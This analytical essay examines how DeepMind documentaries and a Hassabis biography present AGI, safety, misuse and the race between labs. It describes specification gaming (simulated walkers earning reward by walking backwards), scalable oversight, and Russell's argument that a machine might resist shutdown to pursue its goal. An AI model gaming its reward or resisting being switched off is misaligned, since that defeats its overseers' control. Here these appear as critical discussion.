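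Mallaby likes his subject, and says he chose the topic partly because "I love Demis". Asked about Hassabis's ethics, he said that Hassabis cares about safety, and told a story to show that he wasn't just taking Hassabis's word for it. A friend of Mallaby's, a publisher with no technical training, met Hassabis at a children's birthday party and advised him to improve his AI by making two systems compete. DeepMind was already famous for programs that play against themselves, but Hassabis said it was a very good idea. The story shows that Hassabis is kind, as Mallaby intended, but it is little evidence that he cares about safety. It also shows him telling a listener what the listener would enjoy hearing, which is a reason to be careful with thirty hours of his conversation.

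The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man* made a related complaint about the cosy north London pub where many of the interviews seem to take place. It argued that Mallaby keeps returning to the pub to contrast the grounded Hassabis with Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Hassabis had thirty hours of interviews in which to make an impression on Mallaby, while Altman didn't give him an interview.

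Sina's Chinese notice of the book, *《哈萨比斯：谷歌AI之脑》* (2026), calls it the only officially authorised biography of Hassabis. If that means he approved the text, it contradicts Mallaby. The notice carries a disclaimer that its contents are from the internet or an AI service, so Mallaby's own account is better evidence. The biography is authorised in the looser sense that applies to Kohs's films. It differs from the films in that Google doesn't own it and nothing suggests Google paid for it.

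### *The AI Doc*

A documentary by an unconnected director would be a closer match for Kohs's films than any book. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, released in cinemas in spring 2026, may be one. It follows a father-to-be trying to understand AI. Its directors are Charlie Tyrell and Daniel Roher, whose film about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny won an Oscar. *Producers Diane Becker and Ted Tremper on Making THE AI DOC*, Sundance Collab's notice for an online talk, mentions the "Herculean task" of getting interviews with the heads of the leading technology companies. It doesn't name them, so it doesn't establish that Hassabis was one. If he was, his scenes are the nearest thing on film to a control for *The Thinking Game*.

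According to the notice, the producers also planned a public discussion of "maintaining editorial independence with high-stakes documentary participants". This shows that they aimed for independence, but not what they had to agree to in order to film the executives.

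## What does AlphaGo say about AGI, and what was Hassabis saying elsewhere?

Nobody in *AlphaGo* uses the term "artificial general intelligence". In Coconote's automatic transcript of the dialogue, *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, someone mentions "general AI" once, in the first few minutes. About halfway through, someone else mentions "full AI", but only to explain that the Go program was nowhere near it.

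Hassabis does state DeepMind's goal in AlphaGo. Just after Fan Hui arrives at the London office, Hassabis compares the company to the Apollo program and says DeepMind's mission is to understand intelligence, recreate it artificially and then use it to help society with all sorts of other problems. The film's official YouTube description includes the first part of this statement as one of three featured quotations. The whole statement is 48 words long and takes about 20 seconds, and then the conversation returns to Go. An attentive viewer could work out that DeepMind wanted to build a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, but others would probably remember only that it had built a very good Go player and hoped to do some good with the same methods.

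The table lists the main passages about the mission, general intelligence or danger. The lengths are estimates based on word count, at 150 words a minute. The transcript has no speaker names, so some attributions are uncertain.

| Point in the film | What the speaker says | Who speaks | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari demonstration, near the start | A trick that a program found in *Breakout* hints at the potential of general AI | Probably Hassabis | 20 seconds |
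| Fan Hui's visit to London | DeepMind is an Apollo program for AI | Hassabis | 20 seconds |
| After Fan's defeat | Programs that learn can go beyond their programmers and bring breakthroughs in science and medicine | Someone from DeepMind | 25 seconds |
| After game one | People made AlphaGo, so its win is a human achievement | David Silver | 30 seconds |
| Between games two and three | AI may become dangerous, but people are already working on it | Several people, some from DeepMind | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
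| During game five | Machines will win our confidence by guessing better than we do | Unnamed, possibly Martin Rees | 35 seconds |
| After game five | Machines like this one can improve people | Several people | 50 seconds |

These add up to a little over five minutes of the 90-minute film. Kohs gives danger about seven times as much screen time as Hassabis's statement of the mission.

### Two minutes on danger

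The discussion of danger follows Lee's second defeat, when even the reporters covering the match felt low. One speaker describes feeling elated and a little scared, and thinks people find something frightening about a machine that learns on its own. Someone from DeepMind has noticed commentators calling AlphaGo "he" and "she", although it is a very simple program. Another speaker thinks this habit makes it much harder to understand how AI might affect the world. This speaker says discussions of the risks always come with a picture of the Terminator with its red glowing eyes, whereas present-day AI is "closer to a smart washing machine".

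Afterward, one speaker concedes that people are right to see a danger, because developers keep improving these systems and might miss the threshold at which the systems become dangerous. This is the film's most serious warning, and it lasts one sentence. The speaker immediately adds that the good news is that people are already thinking about those dangers.

A speaker who seems to represent DeepMind then suggests that big companies such as IBM and Microsoft could form a working group to make sure AI is used responsibly. DeepMind and Google announced such a group, the Partnership on AI, with Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft in September 2016, before the film premiered in April 2017. The scene ends with praise for the community of researchers who are considering the long term.

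Comparing AlphaGo to a washing machine was reasonable, because AlphaGo could only play Go. But the comparison doesn't address worries about machines that did not exist yet, including the one DeepMind's founders had set out to build. Nobody on screen describes what lies beyond the threshold, so a viewer can't tell whether the concern is misuse by criminals and armies or loss of control over the system. These need different remedies. A working group might help companies agree on which customers to refuse, but it would not by itself give anyone a way to stop a machine that resisted being stopped.

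### Bostrom and Rees

The cast lists include two people who could have explained the more alarming possibility. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had become the best-known writer on the subject with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He feared that a very capable system would competently pursue an objective that differed from what people really wanted, not that it would spontaneously rebel. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had co-founded a research centre at Cambridge to study threats to human survival.

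The film includes none of Bostrom's argument. It is hard to tell which lines are his, but nobody in the film warns of anything worse than the unexplained threshold. Some public warnings at the time were much blunter. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, quotes Bill Gates on people who say AI is not a problem: "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Kohs may have recorded Bostrom making his case and cut it, or he may have asked him only about Go.

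It is also unclear whether Rees speaks the lines during game five. If he does, he tells the audience of *AlphaGo* that machines will earn their trust, even though he is one of the people in Britain best known for worrying about catastrophe.

### How the match answers the worry

Kohs shows two people losing to AlphaGo, first Fan Hui and then Lee. Fan loses all five games in London, walks alone for about an hour, and says on camera that he no longer understands himself. His wife warns him to stay off the internet, where people are saying terrible things about him. He then accepts DeepMind's invitation to return as an adviser, plays the program from morning to night, and finds a serious weakness in it. Before Lee plays in Seoul, viewers have already seen how losing to AlphaGo can end well.

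Fan also supplies many of the film's most memorable thoughts about what the events mean. The Verge's *How will we face being defeated by machines?* (2017) describes him as the most open and poetic person on screen, but notes that he refereed the match in Seoul without being neutral about AlphaGo. Fan teaches the audience how to accept defeat, and his pleasure in the program seems sincere. But he was helping DeepMind by then, and a professional who had stayed angry after losing to AlphaGo would have guided the audience differently.

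Lee's defeats are painful to watch. *A Sad Victory* (2019), a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, is by a viewer who had felt little when the match was in the news but was astonished by how sad nearly everyone in the film looked. DeepMind's people share the mood. Hassabis says he feels "ambivalent", and just afterwards a member of the winning side says they couldn't celebrate because Lee was so disappointed. MIT Technology Review attributes the second remark to Hassabis too, while Practical Ethics attributes it to an unnamed colleague.

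Whoever said it, the regret was for Lee. Hassabis explained his mixed feelings by saying that he was a games player and that Go was the pinnacle of board games. He didn't mention what the victory might mean for other kinds of work, or for the control of more powerful systems. The scene is good evidence that the developers were decent people who took no pleasure in hurting an opponent. It shouldn't reassure anyone about control, because decent people can still build something they don't know how to control.

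Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities, but its 37th move in the second game changes his mind. He calls the move creative and beautiful, and concludes that "surely, AlphaGo is creative", according to the subtitles that a viewer copied out on the website fomties. A DeepMind researcher explains that the program went beyond its human guide and came up with something new.

This seems at odds with what David Silver, whom CNN (2017) identified as the speaker, says after game one. He argues that AlphaGo's success is a human achievement because people created its data, learning algorithm and search algorithm. Both statements are true, since people built the system and it found a move that none of them would have chosen. Although Silver's point is comforting and the later one is thrilling, together they describe the usual worry about loss of control, that a machine made entirely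 by people can still do things they neither intended nor foresaw. Nobody on screen points this out.

### The fault in the program

The strongest material on control in *AlphaGo* is about a bug, which Kohs uses mainly for suspense. Before the match, one of the developers explains that the program understands most Go positions extremely well but has "tricky lumps of knowledge" where it understands very little. There it can become what the team calls delusional, evaluating a group of stones as safe when the opponent has all but captured it. The developers can't predict which positions will cause this, and they run out of time to fix it before they freeze the code.

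In game four, Lee's 78th move sharply lowers AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning, which had been high. The engineers see that the program has searched 95 moves ahead, further than they are used to, and its next few moves are so strange that they expect Lee to laugh. AlphaGo eventually resigns. Lee says afterwards that he wouldn't exchange this one victory for anything in the world, and people in Seoul celebrate in the streets.

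In game five, the program again makes moves that look like mistakes, and the engineers spend hours expecting a humiliating collapse, but it wins. One of them admits that nobody on the team knows Go well enough to judge what it is doing. Safety researchers have since studied this difficulty under the name "scalable oversight", asking how people can supervise a system that is better than they are at the task. DeepMind's engineers could see from the score at the end of each game who had been right. Someone supervising an AI that gives medical or military advice may have to wait much longer to find out, or may never know.

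During this same game, a speaker predicts that we will come to trust machines because they will so often guess better than we could. The editing makes that sound like the lesson of the match, since the engineers doubted the program and it was right. But they had also doubted it one game earlier, and it had been wrong in exactly the way they had feared for weeks. Together, the two games suggest that people can't easily tell a superhuman move from a malfunction. Kohs deserves credit for showing this, although nobody in the film draws the conclusion.

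### "His humanness was expanded"

After the match, the film turns to what people stand to gain. The engineers find that AlphaGo had given Lee's winning move odds of 0.007 per cent, or about one in 14,000. They round this to one in ten thousand, the same odds the program had given its own 37th move. This lets Kohs match a brilliant move by the machine with one by Lee.

A speaker who seems to be Cade Metz, a reporter covering the match for Wired, then says that in a broad sense move 37 "begat" move 78, because move 37 gave Lee a new way of seeing the game. He says that playing a machine expanded Lee's humanness, and that the hope is that the technology will do the same for everyone.

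If the speaker is Metz, the film's most hopeful claim did not come from DeepMind. Lee gives the claim some support when he says the games reminded him why he plays. But the film contains two other explanations for his win, and neither requires the machine to have made him a better player. Observers thought he had relaxed once he had lost the match and had only pride to play for, and the program had a known fault that his style of play was likely to expose.

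The inference from Lee's experience to everyone else's is weaker still. Lee was a world champion who had agreed to the contest, knew its rules, and could leave after five games. The Verge made this objection when the film came out, pointing out that most people will meet automation through star ratings they can't appeal and algorithms they can't understand. A driver whose app stops sending him work has no equivalent of the later games in which Lee found his "divine move".

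Fan Hui has the final words in the film. According to the subtitles in shira.club's *AlphaGo (2017) English Subtitles*, he says an hour and 26 minutes in that the event is over but may be "just the beginning", though he doesn't know of what. He adds that AlphaGo might be able to show people something they have never discovered, and that it might be beautiful.

### A friendlier story than Deep Blue's

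The film's gentle ending resembled the way DeepMind had presented the match in public. In *Deep new*, Bory (2019) compared the publicity around AlphaGo with that around Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Using newspapers, books, live broadcasts and the main documentaries, he found that IBM and the media had presented Deep Blue's match as a fight between humanity and obscure, humanlike hardware, while DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as transparent, un-humanlike software that people could fruitfully cooperate with. Bory argues that AI companies mix familiar plots, games and spectacle to promote their products, and that stories about beauty and trust can affect how people accept intelligent systems into their lives.

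Much of Kohs's film fits this analysis. It shows cooperation in Fan Hui's change of sides and in the closing claim about Lee. It emphasizes software in a scene before the flight to Seoul, when the team loads version 18 of the program onto a laptop and packs it in a case. Viewers see a portable program, whereas Deep Blue's audience saw a supercomputer. The data scientist Brenden Lake, who reviewed the film for MIT Technology Review, called the laptop scene theatrics. AlphaGo had needed 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors to play Fan Hui, and possibly more to play Lee.

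Other parts of the film fit less well. Television presenters in the news clips still call the match a battle between man and machine, and Lee accepts the role of humanity's defender. In game five, DeepMind's engineers can't tell whether the program is winning brilliantly or falling apart, although the percentages and search depths on their control room screens had made it seem transparent until then.

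Bory's evidence shows which story the companies and journalists told, but finding out whether it changed anyone's mind would require studying the audience. The reviews are a small and unrepresentative sample. Lake thought *AlphaGo* "encourages us to embrace the changes still to come", and the parents' guide Common Sense Media took from it the idea that humanity will evolve through contact with AI. Mueller (2017) found the possibilities "both tantalizing and terrifying". Kermode (2017), reviewing the film for Eye for Film, expected that the rest of humanity would eventually have to make the same psychological adjustment as Lee. Practical Ethics observed that the result hadn't felt like a win for humanity. Some of these reviewers were evidently more affected by Lee's expression than by the film's hopeful ending.

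Minocher (2024) instead criticizes the scholars, who he argues tend to treat Go players as ordinary users subjected to an algorithm, when the players have been using AI to work out new plans and new ways of talking about the game. This is closer to the film's view than to its critics', and it fits Fan Hui, who was not a passive victim.

Nearly everyone who explains AI in Kohs's film was a participant in the field, though Kohs himself was not. This reliance on participants is an old habit. According to Bory, Natale and Trudel (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computer scientists who had helped to build AI wrote most of its first histories or commented on the manuscripts. Such accounts describe to the public who matters and where the technology is going. In 1983 Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, warned that a participant's account is at least tinged with bias.

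### The goal and its distance

Hassabis described DeepMind's goal to other audiences in almost the same words. The University of Oxford (2016) published a recording of a public lecture he gave on 24 February 2016, two weeks before the match. In it he again called DeepMind "a sort of Apollo program", explained that it had joined Google to speed up its mission, and said he would end with the bigger picture of where AI was heading. Kohs may have filmed this lecture, since the film's journey begins in the halls of Oxford, according to its publicity, and the Atari demonstration is clearly part of a talk. If so, he used the part about games and left out most of the part about where AI was heading.

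During the week of the match, Hassabis told people in Seoul that DeepMind wanted to "solve intelligence". An interview with him in The Verge that March, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, described AlphaGo as far from DeepMind's only project and not its main one. The Guardian's profile the month before gave the full slogan, which was to solve intelligence first and then everything else.

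The film and the outside record agree on the goal, but the film gives it less attention. Journalists wrote about Go as a step towards general intelligence, while Kohs's film mentions general intelligence in passing.

AlphaGo and Hassabis's public statements at the time also agree about how far away AGI was. People in the film call the AI of 2016 nascent, very limited and nowhere near "full AI", without giving a date. Hassabis usually told audiences that human-level AI was still decades off and that the debate about it should start anyway. Viewers in 2017 heard the same estimate he was giving everyone else, so there is no reason to think the film-makers toned it down. He had changed his mind by the time he stepped down in 2026.

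### Misuse, loss of control and the race

*AlphaGo* is vaguer about misuse than Hassabis was elsewhere. The speakers in the film want companies to use AI ethically and responsibly, but nobody mentions weapons, surveillance or any other harmful use. In July 2015, Hassabis had signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control.

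The gap is much wider on loss of control. People in the film joke about the Terminator, but in January 2015 Hassabis and his two co-founders signed a letter calling for research to keep AI systems robust and beneficial. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with catastrophic risks, and an accompanying list of research problems included how to keep control of very capable systems. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute at Oxford published a paper on interrupting a machine that learns from rewards. Such a machine might learn to avoid being switched off, because it gets no reward while it is off, and they worked out conditions under which it wouldn't learn this.

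Hassabis went further at a conference that the same charity held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. He sat on a panel about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in practically every field, with Bostrom, Elon Musk and six others. The physicist Max Tegmark, who chaired the panel, began by asking whether superintelligence was possible, and the panel agreed that it was. Hassabis also signed the conference's principles. One calls for planning for catastrophic or existential risks from AI in proportion to their expected impact, and another calls for strict safety and control measures on systems that can improve themselves.

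*AlphaGo* premiered about three months later. Someone who knew only the film would think DeepMind regarded fear of powerful machines as mostly a confusion caused by science fiction, with a small real problem that sensible people had under control. But DeepMind's chief executive considered superintelligence possible and had signed a statement about existential risk, as anyone who had been at Asilomar would know. The film's single sentence about a threshold keeps it from contradicting him outright, but it leaves out what the danger is, how bad it could be, and that he took it seriously. These omissions soften his position so much that they nearly change its substance.

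Maureen Dowd's Vanity Fair article from spring 2017 contains a livelier version of Hassabis's views. She describes a conversation years earlier at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk said he was working on the most important project in the world, colonising other planets. Hassabis replied that his own project was more important, because he was developing superintelligence. Musk said this was one reason to colonise Mars, as people would need somewhere to go if AI turned on them. Hassabis, amused, answered that the AI would follow them there. His answer was a joke, and Dowd was retelling a private conversation, so the story is poor evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was. It does show that he knew the argument well and was comfortable using the word "superintelligence", which nobody says in Kohs's film.

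*AlphaGo* does not discuss whether developers should slow down as they approach AGI. At Asilomar, Hassabis said that work on coordination needed to start straight away, to avoid a race to the finish in which people cut corners on safety. He expected coordination between governments to be especially hard. He also signed principles saying that developers should cooperate to avoid skimping on safety standards. Wanting to avoid a race is a weaker commitment than promising to slow down, and it was an easy point to make in 2017, when he thought the finish was decades away. Even so, he was describing a danger that would come from competing laboratories, including his own. The closest the film comes to this is the proposed working group, which its advocate presents as good practice and never connects with competition.

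### Did a film about a board game need to discuss AGI?

Most of these gaps have an innocent explanation. Kohs had gone to Seoul to record a Go match, and he had 90 minutes to explain an unfamiliar game, introduce two champions and a team of engineers, and cover five long games. Viewers don't expect a documentary about a match to cover the long-term effects of the technology behind it, and leaving them out doesn't suggest that the director was hiding them.

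The explanation accounts well for how little time the film spends on DeepMind's mission. Twenty seconds is enough to tell viewers why DeepMind was interested in Go, and anyone who wanted more could read the newspapers. The explanation also fits the absence of any mention of races between laboratories, since DeepMind had no rival in the story Kohs was telling.

It works less well for danger, because Kohs chose to include the subject. The film spends more than two minutes on whether people should be afraid of AI, so it is fair to ask whether those minutes represent what its subjects believed. Explaining Bostrom's argument in one sentence would have taken no longer than the complaint about pictures of the Terminator. The film also goes beyond Go at the end, moving from Lee Sedol to a hope about what machines might do for "all of us", so Kohs had room for a sentence about the harm they might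 do.

Still, the tone was not unusual for the time. The New Yorker reported in 2015 that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible, or a distraction from nearer problems, and that AI could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI institute in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". The Verge criticised the film's limited treatment of AI's wider challenges, but it meant jobs, news feeds and addictive apps, and it told readers that AI wasn't about to go rogue and seize the nuclear codes. A director who asked a dozen AI researchers about the risks in 2016 could easily have heard little alarm.

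DeepMind's founders, however, did not share the typical researcher's opinion. They had started a company to build general intelligence when most of their colleagues thought the idea eccentric, and they took its dangers more seriously for the same reason that they took its prospects seriously. Kohs's film shows their ambition but makes them seem as calm about the dangers as a typical researcher, and less worried than Hassabis had said he was. Kohs may not have known how unusual they were, since he was learning the subject as he filmed.

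## What does The Thinking Game say about AGI and its dangers?

People talk far more openly about AGI in *The Thinking Game* than in *AlphaGo*. They use the term within the first few minutes, define it, and discuss war, surveillance, lost jobs and machines that nobody can control. Kohs spends roughly ten of the film's 84 minutes on the dangers, about four times as long as in *AlphaGo*. But the clearest warnings about loss of control don't seem to come from Hassabis, and Kohs follows both long discussions of danger with something more comforting.

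It is hard to tell who says what in the film. The software services VideoHighlight and Deciphr have published automatic summaries of the dialogue, which follow the film in order but rarely name a speaker and are unreliable for exact wording. Biosagenda, a Dutch cinema guide, lists 43 people who appear and gives their jobs. At least 18 worked at DeepMind, including Helen King, a senior director of responsibility, and Thomas Lue, the general counsel and head of governance. The outsiders include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, Margaret Levi, a political scientist at Stanford, and Kenneth Cukier, an editor at The Economist. The physicists Stephen Hawking and J. Robert Oppenheimer appear in archive footage. Some of these people can be recognised in the summaries by distinctive remarks they had also made elsewhere.

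### From a safety summit back to Pong

In the opening scene, an AI assistant mistakes a squash racket for a badminton racket. News clips about the speed of AI follow, and people in some of them sound worried. Hassabis then says that his life's goal is to solve AGI and to use AI on the hardest scientific problems along the way. He compares its importance to that of electricity or fire. The film then shows a news report on the first global AI safety summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

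At this point, nobody in the film has explained what the summit was supposed to make safe. Viewers mostly learn from the alarm that AGI is important and that governments have begun to think so too. Kohs then goes back more than a decade, to when hardly anyone thought AGI was important.

He says little about danger in his account of the founding, which is mainly about people taking the founders for cranks. Academics found AI an embarrassing subject, and investors wanted to know how a company that planned to solve intelligence would make money. Hassabis looked for backers who would invest because they thought the idea was cool. For its first two years DeepMind had no website and kept its address secret. Marcus Chen, the video executive who listed the film's viewing figures, picked out the story of a job candidate who texted the address to his wife in case he was about to be kidnapped.

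The Atari scenes first show viewers what "general" means. DeepMind's program received only the pixels and the score, and had to learn what it controlled and how to win. It was hopeless at *Pong* at first, then scored a point, and within three months no human could match it. The same method worked on about fifty games, and someone in the film calls this one of the first examples of general intelligence in a machine.

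That is a modest kind of generality. DeepMind used one learning method for every game but trained a separate network on each, so a network that had mastered *Pong* couldn't play *Breakout*. Much later in the film, someone defines full AGI as a system that can do any cognitive task a person can, and perhaps go far beyond that. This definition is stricter than the one in the distributor's publicity. Viewers hear the same word for both and could easily overestimate how much progress toward full AGI the fifty Atari games represented.

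Hassabis explains the sale to Google as a way to reach AGI sooner. In this account, the main risk is that AGI will come too late for the people who want to build it. DeepMind needed more computing power than it could afford, and although its investors didn't want to sell, he thought the deal was best for the mission. He says there was no time to waste, and asks how many billions a person would give for another five years of life to finish what they had set out to do.

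### The race that followed AlphaGo

After the match against Ke Jie, someone says that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment" and started a space race in AI. In 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit, and the alarmed Americans spent heavily on science. According to Deciphr, the speaker calls the winning side "we", so it was probably someone from Google or DeepMind. It may have been Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google's parent company, who attended the match.

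If the speaker is right, DeepMind helped start an international race for a technology that other people in the film find frightening. Kohs doesn't examine this before moving on to AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games, and then to Hassabis's childhood playing chess. The race comes across mainly as evidence of AlphaGo's importance.

A lighter scene soon afterwards, about simulated bodies learning to cross an obstacle course, has some of the film's best material on control. The researchers reward a body for moving forward and let the program discover how to use its joints. Another automatic summary, by WordSpike, lists walking backwards among the odd results. Safety researchers call this specification gaming, which means that a program earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. It is harmless and funny in a simulated figure, but the same gap between what people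 rewarded and what they wanted could do serious damage in a system that ran a power grid or a company.

### What the speakers fear after StarCraft

The first long discussion of danger arises from *StarCraft*, a computer war game. Each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy an opponent whose movements are mostly hidden. There are no turns, so players must make decisions continuously. DeepMind's program AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals, and in the exhibition match viewers see it issuing commands at great speed. Someone observes that the research might look military to outsiders.

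The next dangers the film covers are all forms of misuse. A speaker admits to being very worried about some military uses of AI and says societies must stay in control of it. The film also discusses wars that move too fast for people to understand, and more powerful surveillance. The British Board of Film Classification noted brief footage of missiles being launched in war zones, so Kohs shows real weapons as well as animated ones.

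The next question, about loss of control, is how people could keep power forever over something more powerful than themselves. Russell asked this in nearly the same words in his 2021 BBC lectures, and he is probably the speaker here. Then someone imagines AI outsmarting financial markets and human researchers, and perhaps subduing humanity with weapons that people can't understand. This closely follows a sentence in a 2014 newspaper article by Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The voice is very likely Hawking's, from an archive recording.

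*AlphaGo* mentioned a "threshold" beyond which AI might become dangerous but didn't explain it. *The Thinking Game* shows what some experts think lies beyond that threshold. It doesn't explain why a machine would try to subdue anyone, which sceptics find hardest to believe, so the warning can sound like the Terminator again. Russell's usual explanation doesn't require malice. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off.

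DeepMind's side gives two answers to these dangers. The first is that Google promised, when it bought the laboratory, not to use its technology for military surveillance. This is the only definite rule in the discussion, and it covers one kind of misuse. The second is that technology is neutral and its effects depend on how society chooses to use it. The reviewer for Next Best Picture attributes this view to Hassabis and calls it empty.

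Some people in the film dispute the idea that technology is neutral. One says that nobody can look at gunpowder and make only firecrackers, and a later speaker says technology always carries its makers' values. If AI is neutral, a laboratory can build it in good conscience and work for sensible laws about its use, but if some uses follow almost inevitably from building it, the builders share responsibility for those uses even if they dislike them. Kohs includes both views on neutrality and doesn't ask Hassabis to reply to the gunpowder remark.

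### Oppenheimer as a warning

When Hassabis first asked Kohs about recording DeepMind's work, he used the Manhattan Project as a measure of historical importance. In the film, the project serves as a warning. The argument is that Oppenheimer and the other leaders got caught up in the excitement of finding out whether they could build the bomb, and didn't think early enough about the morality of building it. Hassabis mentions Oppenheimer more than once, according to Next Best Picture.

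The comparison with Oppenheimer is unusual for a company film, and it does Hassabis some credit. It also suggests a convenient lesson, that scientists who think about ethics early enough can avoid Oppenheimer's regrets. But some of the bomb's scientists did think about ethics before anyone used it. In June 1945, a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory argued against a surprise attack on Japan, and 70 scientists signed a petition the following month. They failed because the decision belonged to the government. DeepMind's scientists might be in the same position with Google, however good their intentions.

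The Manhattan Project's beginning is at least as relevant as its end. Many of the physicists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else kept working even though that reason for joining was gone.

The same passage contains the film's best-known statement of caution. A speaker says that "move fast and break things", a motto from Facebook's early years, is exactly the wrong approach to building this technology, because people can't risk breaking things and repairing them afterwards. Next Best Picture attributes the line to an unnamed neuroscientist. This could well be Hassabis, who trained as a neuroscientist and told Manyika much the same about the hacker mentality of building first.

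It seems to conflict with his explanation for selling DeepMind, that there was no time to waste. The two are compatible if he means that researchers should make discoveries quickly but release them slowly. That is a respectable policy, but it requires someone who can decide when a system is ready and resist pressure from a company with products to launch. Nobody in the film describes such a procedure, although King and Lue, whose jobs included responsibility and governance, are both in the cast.

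Kohs then cuts from the subject of weapons that humanity can't understand to Hassabis at eight, buying his first computer with his winnings from a chess tournament. The film follows him through computer games and Cambridge, giving viewers several minutes to get to like him.

### The second discussion: goals, jobs and an alien email

The longest discussion of AGI comes after the AlphaFold team wins the 2018 protein contest but is still disappointed. Hassabis estimates that AGI will need about a dozen more big breakthroughs and hopes to see it in his lifetime. Another speaker says it feels like a race. Researchers describe programs that learned to cooperate in team games without being programmed to. Then a person chats with an AI called Alpha about Michelangelo's painting of God reaching out to Adam, and a speaker predicts that AGI will divide human history into before and after.

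The worries that follow are more varied than those after *StarCraft*. One speaker asks what the overall goal of such a system should be and, if the goal were human happiness, how anyone would define it. This is the walking figures' problem on a larger scale, because a machine would pursue whatever definition it was given, including any mistakes in it. Kohs puts the two scenes far apart, so only an alert viewer is likely to connect them.

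Another speaker wonders why developers make AI seem so human, when this exploits a human weakness. Someone compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and says that society must support displaced workers. The speaker may be Levi, who has written about labour unions. Others worry about increasingly sophisticated disinformation and about how anyone will govern AI when it is moving so fast.

Near the end of the film, a speaker says that if humanity received an email announcing the arrival of a superior alien civilisation, every government would hold emergency meetings, implying that AGI deserves the same response. Chen attributes this to Hassabis, but Russell tells the same story in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, so the speaker is almost certainly Russell. The mistake is easy to make because the film has dozens of speakers and centres on Hassabis. It also makes Hassabis look better by crediting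 DeepMind's chief executive with an outside critic's warning.

Job losses are a form of social disruption, meaning harm to people's work and institutions. This differs from misuse and loss of control because it can happen even if nobody intends it and the machines follow instructions. The table sorts the main dangers in the film.

| Danger | Kind | Probable speaker | Remedy proposed on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
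| Wars too fast for people to follow; surveillance | Misuse | Unclear | Google's promise; control by society |
| Something more powerful than people | Loss of control | Russell | None |
| Outsmarting humanity and subduing it | Loss of control | Hawking, in archive footage | None |
| A badly chosen goal | Loss of control | Unclear | Careful thought about goals |
| AI that seems human and exploits people's weaknesses | Misuse or social disruption, depending on the maker's purpose | Unclear | Attention to values |
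| Workers displaced by machines | Social disruption | Perhaps Levi | Support for those workers |
| Disinformation | Misuse | Unclear | Governance |
| AGI arriving before anyone has prepared | Mainly loss of control | Russell | An emergency effort by governments |

Hassabis's own remarks are mostly about how people use technology and how scientists should behave. The Reviews Hub reports him saying that people will have to control AGI and manage it selectively to prevent its misuse. None of the warnings about a machine escaping control is clearly his. The film's remedies are vague apart from Google's promise, and Kohs shows no one doing safety research. Before *AlphaGo* came out, DeepMind already had researchers working on how to keep learning machines from resisting shutdown, so Kohs could have filmed some of them.

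### AlphaFold as the answer

The number of entries on each subject in VideoHighlight's outline is a rough guide to how Kohs divided the film. Scaled to the film's length, the entries come to about 11 minutes on danger, 24 on AlphaFold and proteins, and about 12 on Hassabis's life before DeepMind. The figure for danger is probably too high, because the outline summarizes only dialogue. The passages on danger are nearly all talk, while the AlphaFold scenes also show people working and waiting. The true figures may be closer to nine minutes on danger and nearly half an hour on AlphaFold.

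The order of the scenes matters more than the totals, because viewers see DeepMind's AI do something difficult and good just after hearing that humanity isn't ready for AGI. The alien email is followed immediately by a call to redouble the effort on protein folding, with the explanation that useful inventions should appear on the way to AGI. DeepMind forms a special team, and the pandemic closes the office. Some staff work from home on a protein that the coronavirus uses to weaken the immune system. Then the team wins the 2020 contest and gives the results away.

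Kohs and his editor moved at least part of the AGI discussion to a point before AlphaFold's victory, where the victory could serve as a reply to it. The special team started work after the 2018 contest and won in late 2020, but DeepMind didn't announce its first large language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, until December 2021. The chat about Michelangelo therefore almost certainly took place after the victory.

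Ending with AlphaFold's success works well as storytelling. The first half of the film makes large claims for AI, and the AlphaFold team has just admitted how far it still has to go, so a success is overdue. Kohs also had good reason to finish with the work that won a Nobel Prize.

AlphaFold addresses only some of the worries about AGI. It is evidence that AI can help medicine and that DeepMind was willing to share a valuable result. That has some bearing on misuse, since DeepMind could have kept the structures for itself. But AlphaFold is almost no evidence about loss of control. It only predicts the shapes of proteins. It has no plans and can't act in the world, so building it gives nobody practice in restraining a system that can. A laboratory with a safe record on such tools might still lose control of its first AGI.

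### If AGI is coming anyway

An unidentified speaker in the second discussion says that AGI is coming whether or not DeepMind builds it, so people should create institutions to protect themselves. The speaker adds that this will take global coordination, which humanity seems to be getting worse at. In Deciphr's version, the speaker refers to DeepMind as "here", so this is probably a member of staff rather than Russell or Levi.

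There are good reasons to accept the claim. By the time of the safety summit, several well-funded companies in America and China were working on more general systems, and any one of them could have closed without stopping the others. The speaker also draws a modest conclusion from the claim, that institutions are needed, and does not say that DeepMind must therefore build AGI first.

The film's structure still makes that second conclusion feel natural. If nobody can prevent AGI, the only choice left is who will make it, and Kohs has shown viewers thoughtful people who want to. They worry about Oppenheimer's example, reject the idea of moving fast and breaking things, and share their discoveries with the world. Kohs shows no rival laboratory at comparable length, and no one who thinks careful people should decline to build AGI.

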